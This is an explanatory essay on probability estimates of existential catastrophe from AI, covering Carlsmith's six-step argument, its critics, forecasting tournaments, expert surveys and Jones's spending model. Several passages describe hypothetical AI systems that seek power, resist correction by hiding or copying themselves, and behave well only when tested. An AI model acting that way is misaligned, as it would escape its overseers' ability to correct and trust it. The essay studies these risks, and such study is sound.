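As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the same three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, for an overall estimate of 77%. The number of steps cannot explain that gap. Soares expects AI to pass quickly from being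 fairly harmless to being able to kill everyone, so he thinks a survivable disaster that alarms people is unlikely to come first.

Soares also pointed out that survival can be broken into steps. Suppose that humanity survives only if advanced AI arrives late enough, researchers are competent enough and the technical problem is easy enough. At 50% each, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%. The same middling probabilities can therefore produce a very low or a very high risk, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is broken into steps. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. For example, humanity might survive even if AI came early.

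Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method entirely, which Arbital quotes, seems too strong. One commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that good forecasters sometimes break up questions in this way to correct the opposite error, overestimation. People often overestimate the chance that a dispute will end in war because they overlook the steps in between. Carlsmith likewise argued that people who guess a probability directly can overlook how many things a disaster requires. The best protection against both errors is probably to make the estimate in several ways and investigate any large difference between the answers.

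### Disasters that the chain leaves out

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. The two kinds of model are compatible, since each condition in a disjunctive model can itself require several steps.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out power-seeking by less advanced systems and by systems that nobody had a strong incentive to build, such as one a researcher built out of curiosity. It also leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power for themselves. If such misuse had an independent 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, combining it with Carlsmith's 5% estimate would give a total risk of just under 10%.

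For these reasons he calls his estimate a lower bound, though it is one only if his six credences are right. He would add a percentage point or two for other disasters caused by power-seeking AI. In the forum discussion of the draft, he was less definite and said that these other disasters made up no more than about half of the risk, which would allow a total of about 10%.

Adding routes to disaster can overstate the total risk, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Ten routes at 10% each give a total of 65% if they are treated as independent, but the true total could be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same failure. The overlapping risks in the Delphi study pose a similar problem.

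### Changing two steps

Steps 3 and 5 are among the hardest to judge. The table shows the total for different values of these two, with Carlsmith's figures for the other four.

| | Step 5 at 20% | Step 5 at 40% | Step 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 3 at 20%** | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| **Step 3 at 40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Step 3 at 80%** | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

Two people can both estimate the total risk at 5.1% and still need quite different plans. If one puts step 3 at 80% and step 5 at 20%, they think safe systems are hard to build but people usually contain the damage, so emergency powers to shut systems down may be the most valuable thing to protect. If the other puts step 3 at 20% and step 5 at 80%, they think society has little chance of recovering from a serious failure, so most of the effort should go into preventing one.

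Real disagreements also concentrate in particular steps. A dozen outside reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the six steps to a group of superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's account of the results, gives their median answers in May 2023 as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first four multiply to about 10%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Almost all of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters is about the last two steps, which cover what follows a trillion dollars of damage. His figures for those steps multiply to 38%, and theirs to 2%.

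Part of that difference is ethical, because someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without human control can accept step 5 and reject step 6. If the superforecasters had used 95% for step 6, their product would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

When the superforecasters gave a single probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six steps. This could mean that they neglected to condition each step on the earlier ones, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when everyone's estimates are consistent. Suppose that one person gives two steps 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median of the three people's totals is 9%. Carlsmith became only somewhat more sceptical of his own view after seeing the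 results, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him.

### Why an AI might want power

Steps 3 and 4 rely on an idea that Bostrom called instrumental convergence. In 2012 he argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. For example, an AI system meant to cure a disease, win at chess or run a company will probably do better with more money and computing power, and it can't do its task if someone switches it off.

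This is also why Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive waste is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. An AI system with the wrong aims might resist correction by hiding what it was doing, copying itself to other computers or paying people to help it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him do many things he cares about, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, but the argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems seeking power on that scale.

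Thorstad also argues that it is not enough for AI systems to be misaligned to some degree, since a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The usual examples of worse misalignment come from very simple programs. In one, researchers rewarded a program for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing, would make comparable mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

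He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can choose any one of ten states and stay there for ever, and one of them is being switched off. Being switched off is the best choice in only one in ten of the possible ways to assign ten different rewards to the states. In this sense, "most" goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

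Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states. An agent in Dreamland does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the outside world has nine, the best state is in Dreamland in 90 cases out of 99. By the same counting, most agents would go there of their own accord, and the danger would be easy to remove. If that conclusion seems absurd, it is because counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street does not do so by luck, even though many possible sets of values would favour robbing her.

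This objection is convincing against the theorem as evidence about real systems, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's argument. Thorstad demands proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Step 4 requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, and step 5 adds up the effects of all of them. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Many AI systems that each sought a moderate amount of money, computing power or independence could leave people in a similar position.

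The conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence. A good answer shows that a model can predict what people approve of, which a capable system with bad aims would also be able to do. Carlsmith warns that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would catch. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's steps, lists as a related precondition that some systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in real use. Good behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what such systems will do afterwards.

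Thorstad's critique is a good reason to lower the credence in step 3, perhaps by half, which would bring the total down to 2.6%, but it does not justify a figure close to zero. As one of the outside reviewers of the original report, he had given step 3 only 0.1% and step 5 only 0.5%. To support numbers that small, he would need evidence that AI systems will be safe, as well as flaws in the arguments that they will be dangerous.

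### What the 5% refers to

Step 5 is about humanity losing power, which could happen permanently without people dying out, so quoting the 5% as the chance that AI will kill everyone misreads it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three possible endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. These can overlap, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a disaster that destroyed every government might leave survivors in many places.

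The paper gives no probability of its own. It argues that a single extinction figure is informative only when its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people will use AI are clear. Carlsmith's estimate does fairly well by this standard. It has a date and a defined outcome, and steps 2 to 4 describe which systems people will build and why they will use them. The evidence is less clear for step 1, where he relies mainly on forecasts made elsewhere, and for step 6, which he says he thought little about.

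The time horizon alone can change an estimate considerably. The superforecasters who gave 1% for 2070 also gave a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The comparison is only approximate because the two questions define the AI systems differently.

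*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also shows how to count disasters without assuming that they are independent. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* any of the three permanent endpoints. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

If *C* has a 10% chance and leads to a permanent endpoint 20% of the time, the first term is 2%. The second term covers permanent endpoints reached without *C*, for instance if people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. If the second term is 3%, the total is 5%. Carlsmith's chain could miss this kind of loss of control, because step 4 requires AI systems to do a great deal of damage first.

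The paper also warns that a safety measure can change the mix of disasters as well as their number. Suppose better monitoring lowers the probability of step 4 in Carlsmith's chain from 65% to 40%, but prevents only failures that people would have contained anyway. The remaining failures are more dangerous on average, so the probability of step 5 rises from 40% to 65%. The product of the two steps is 26% before and after, so the monitoring does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

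### What has changed since 2021

Recent evidence most clearly raises the probabilities of steps 1 and 2. When Carlsmith wrote, GPT-3 was the best-known language model. In October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* described systems in ordinary use that operate software tools and carry out long series of actions, sometimes with little supervision. Companies are evidently willing to pay for AI that plans and acts, which was the main uncertainty in step 2. If both steps are now 95% likely and the other estimates stay the same, the total rises from 5.1% to 8.9%.

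Early arrival also affects the later steps. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070. If APS systems arrive in the next few years, researchers will have had much less time, so the probabilities for steps 3 to 5 should be somewhat higher. But such systems would probably resemble today's, so experiments on current models would be a better guide to them.

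The evidence on step 3 itself is mixed. Its probability should be lower because language models understand instructions and moral reasons far better than the programs in the older examples did. But as Thorstad acknowledges, even current systems remain difficult to interpret, so developers often cannot check what a system is aiming for.

No AI system has yet done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. This lowers the probability of step 4 only slightly, because systems capable of such damage are so new. Carlsmith also expected more capable systems to give fewer warnings, since they could better predict which attempts to seek power people would detect. There is still hardly any direct evidence about step 5, and the estimate for step 6 depends mostly on ethics.

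Step 3 therefore largely determines whether Carlsmith's original figure now looks too high or too low. With steps 1 and 2 at 95% and the last three unchanged, the overall probability is 4.5% if step 3 is 20%, and 13.4% if it is 60%.

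## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his six steps gave very different total probabilities for the same argument. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether such gaps close when both sides have months to argue and can earn money by persuading each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Everyone gave their final forecasts by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

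### How it worked

The participants answered 172 questions. Some asked for short-term forecasts, such as how well AI systems would do on a mathematics test in two or three years, and others asked about the period up to 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10% of all people within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

The tournament had four stages, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. In the last stage, teams read other teams' written arguments before everyone gave a final forecast.

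According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for arguments that persuaded others, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and good guesses about what other participants would say, rather than for predicting extinction.

### The size of the gap

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the first row, the experts are specialists in AI.

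| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Experts thought a catastrophe about twice as likely as superforecasters did. They also seem to have thought a catastrophe more likely to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough probability of 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters. The sixfold gap over extinction therefore comes slightly more from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction than from disagreement about whether one would happen.

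Many of the written arguments were about that second stage. Sceptics pointed out that about 10,000 people live in tribes with no outside contact, twice the number needed to avoid extinction by the tournament's definition, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Others thought an AI system might release a new pathogen, by accident or on purpose. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone.

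None of these questions covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so the 3% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which is about losing power.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. In line with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

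Participants also recalled problems with the discussion itself, such as slow replies, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

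The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out whether better discussion would narrow their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the problem and came to understand one another's arguments, but barely converged. They also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They could expect even the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

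The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% probability to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come, so the sceptics' 0.12% is a poor summary of how safe they think AI is.

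### Why honesty does not pay

A forecast of extinction lacks most of an insurer's advantages. The usual method of rewarding forecasters, a proper scoring rule, also does not work for it. Under such a rule, people expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p* expects a score of

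*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the best choice is *p* = *q*.

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to apply the penalty in the first term on the left. Only (1 − *q*)*p*² remains, and it is lowest when *p* is zero. A forecaster would therefore do best to report 0%, whether they believe the risk is 10% or 90%. Even forecasters who ignored this incentive would have to wait until 2100 for their scores. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback is so slow.

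### Predicting the other forecasters

The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with good track records into separate teams and paying each person for being close to the median forecast of another team. If everyone expects the others to be careful and accurate, the best way to match them should be to try to forecast accurately.

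They illustrate the idea with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers agree. If they all write 0, they win without doing any work. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody will, they have to do it too to win.

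This solution assumes that people who work hard expect one another to reach the same answer. The tournament is evidence against that assumption for extinction, since the participants studied the question for months and did not agree. If the assumption fails, Bob's best strategy is to find out what the others believe, whether or not they are right.

Reciprocal scoring works for short-term questions. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Participants were randomly divided into three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which included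 the range of each forecast as well as its midpoint, the accuracy group had a small advantage. But there is plenty of data on temperatures and oil prices, so the superforecasters were likely to be near the truth. Rewarding people for matching superforecasters' views on extinction might only reproduce the superforecasters' errors.

The method can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who finds important evidence will ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams would help when the evidence is an obscure foreign article, but not when a forecaster's judgement is unpopular. If everyone else is going to say 1%, a person with good reasons for 20% still earns the prize by saying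 1%.

Participants in the tournament gave their own probabilities separately from their predictions of other people's, so nobody had to hide a belief to win. But this separation also meant that the prize for predicting others gave participants no direct reason to make their own long-range forecasts carefully.

Within both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This is only a weak reason to trust the lower figures, because predicting others well can come from knowing one's peers' opinions rather than from insight into AI. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

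### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by 2025. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. Participants had also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models.

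| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Neither group did well, but the experts did better on every row. The olympiad result was about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should therefore now put about 79% of their trust in the experts. The four results are far from independent, because faster progress in language models helped with all of them, so together they favour the experts by much less than the 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give.

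The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters may have expected less change in general, which would make them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

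Individual participants from both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were easy to forecast this way because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

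The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. It found no correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts, and the most accurate quarter of the participants did not differ noticeably from the least accurate quarter in their views about extinction. Nobody can yet use the results to declare either side more credible on extinction. The results also don't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions, because the main groups of participants differed very little in accuracy, and small differences on 38 questions may be mostly luck.

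Agreement about how fast AI will advance would not settle the matter either. Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, and the experts' median for extinction from AI rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high.

More of the tournament's questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

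By then, AI systems may be the best short-range forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but was 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test. AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers may learn much faster which methods work for forecasts a few months ahead. But an AI system has no more of a track record on extinction than a person does, and its estimate may largely repeat the human estimates in its training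 data.

### Surveys, a standing panel and a personal estimate

Most published figures come from surveys in which people spend minutes on the question, without debating it or having their forecasts scored. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey, conducted in autumn 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. When the question specified that this would result from people being unable to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but a median twice as high for the narrower question suggests that many of them had no settled probability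 in mind.

The format in which people answer can greatly change their estimates. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given different examples to guide them. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants would have been less affected by the format because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

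People can be experts in building AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about basic ideas in AI safety were the least worried. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) They may be less worried because they have not heard the arguments, or they may have ignored the arguments because they already found the danger implausible. Selection can also push estimates up. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

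The institute now has a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and will survey its AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The institute had to correct its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which had reported panellists' predictions of other people's judgements as the panellists' own beliefs. Such predictions, known as reciprocal forecasts, are easy to misread.

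In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

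These figures are not probabilities of extinction, so comparing them with the 3% from 2022 does not show whether experts have become more or less worried. Separate figures for slow and rapid progress are easier to use than one overall number because a reader who has followed AI since the survey can give more weight to the scenario that looks more realistic.

The experts also gave a 62% chance to a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, they apparently see a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which would make the overall chance by then about 16%. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance to catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities by 2030. Their financial threshold was the same, but their threshold for deaths was a million. The Delphi estimate is higher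 even though its condition looks harder to meet, perhaps because the two panels had different members and the questions were worded differently.

Some individual estimates are much higher than these medians. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). That is over three times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts, for a period about an eighth as long. The Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, adds that this was his personal view rather than the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. He also said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That statement is useful evidence because Hubinger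 knows a great deal about current AI systems and how companies test them. His 10% estimate is weaker evidence, because he gave no calculation that others could check, and newspapers are more likely to report a frightening estimate than a reassuring one.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They consider the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, so they see the disagreement in its results as especially strong evidence that such estimates are unreliable. A quarter of its AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters put it close to zero.

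They argue that nobody can justify these particular probabilities to a sceptic, though they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence, and technology and politics have no theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from a record of small ones. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people could rely on only if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

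Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could establish such a record for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000. But if each answers a different set of ordinary questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably by their Brier scores.

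That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters instead answered the same questions, and the organisers chose only questions with true probabilities below 1%, a similar calculation shows that roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could then learn who exaggerates the probabilities of rare events, though telling a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million would take far more questions. They still could not learn who is right about extinction, because the other rare events might have little in common with it. This lack of comparable cases is a much stronger objection than the number of questions needed.

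Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe in the power of AI are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, which may encourage forecasters to estimate too high. These biases are plausible, but the first 38 answers show that participants underestimated the speed of AI progress. Those answers also weaken the claim that governments should trust forecasting specialists more than AI experts if they trust anyone, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the specialists did worse on AI.

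The two critics prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on jobs. The tournament's participants were poor at predicting milestones too, but this was clear after only three years.

### A decision without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting under their essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high.

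In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay, Molly Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities can complement scenarios and other tools, and that they make forecasters accountable because others can check who has been right about AI progress. The accountability argument holds for milestones, but for extinction the main advantage of stating a number is that other people can see what a recommendation depends on.

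For a particular decision, it may be enough to know whether the risk is above some threshold. A researcher whom Gary Marcus quotes in a newsletter on AI makes this point, and suggests working out the threshold first. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of its level, but would cost 80,000 lives by slowing down medical research. If the risk is *p*, the rule saves

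0.1 × *p* × 8 billion = 800 million × *p*

lives among people now alive. It is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.01%. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far above that, so the dispute between them makes no difference. If the rule would cost 8 million lives, the threshold is 1%, and the two medians support opposite decisions.

A government that rejects the cheaper rule because nobody knows *p* acts as it would if it were sure *p* was below 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a state needs a justification that reasonable people could accept before it limits their freedom. That is a good reason to demand strong arguments for restrictions. But allowing a company to build a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so both choices need justification.

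In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends tools for expressing uncertainty without a single probability. In the example, an official could check whether each rule is worthwhile at every probability from 0.1% to 12%, and would find that only the cheaper one is.

A low overall probability can also be misleading, because forecasters take into account what they expect governments to do. Some participants gave low estimates partly because they expected regulation to work. Their figures are therefore not a good argument against regulation, since they would have given higher estimates if they had expected none.

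To make forecasts more useful for policy, Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for the probability of an outcome as things stand, and then for its probability if a government immediately adopted a certain policy and everything else stayed the same. If a panel answered 3% and 2.5%, it would be estimating that the policy reduces the risk by half a percentage point. A government needs to compare this reduction with the policy's cost, although a panel that overestimated both probabilities tenfold would also overestimate the reduction tenfold.

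## Jones's calculation of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

Most safety measures cost money, so to compare their costs with the lives they might save, economists put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the standard American price to calculate how much of its income a society should spend on making AI less dangerous. His main calculation counts only people alive today, so it excludes Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

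### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a society will pay to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists estimate this value from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

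Jones uses $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

This calculation goes beyond the evidence, because the wages and purchases usually involve risks of around one in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than 1%. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one, because losing $100,000 hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing $1,000. The $100,000 is also what someone would pay to remove the whole risk, which no known programme could do.

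### The condition for the best amount

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. Spending more on safety means consuming less now, but it improves the chance of living to enjoy later years. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way. Jones writes this condition as

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If consumption is $56,000 a year and the person's remaining life is worth $10 million, *v* is about 180.

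For a rough minimum, Jones supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, and that the risk is 1%. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so safety spending should be at least 1.8% of consumption, or about $1,000 a person.

### Jones's baseline

The full model needs to specify how the risk falls as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If society spends *Y* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

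0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^*Y*.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. This spending totals 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
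| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

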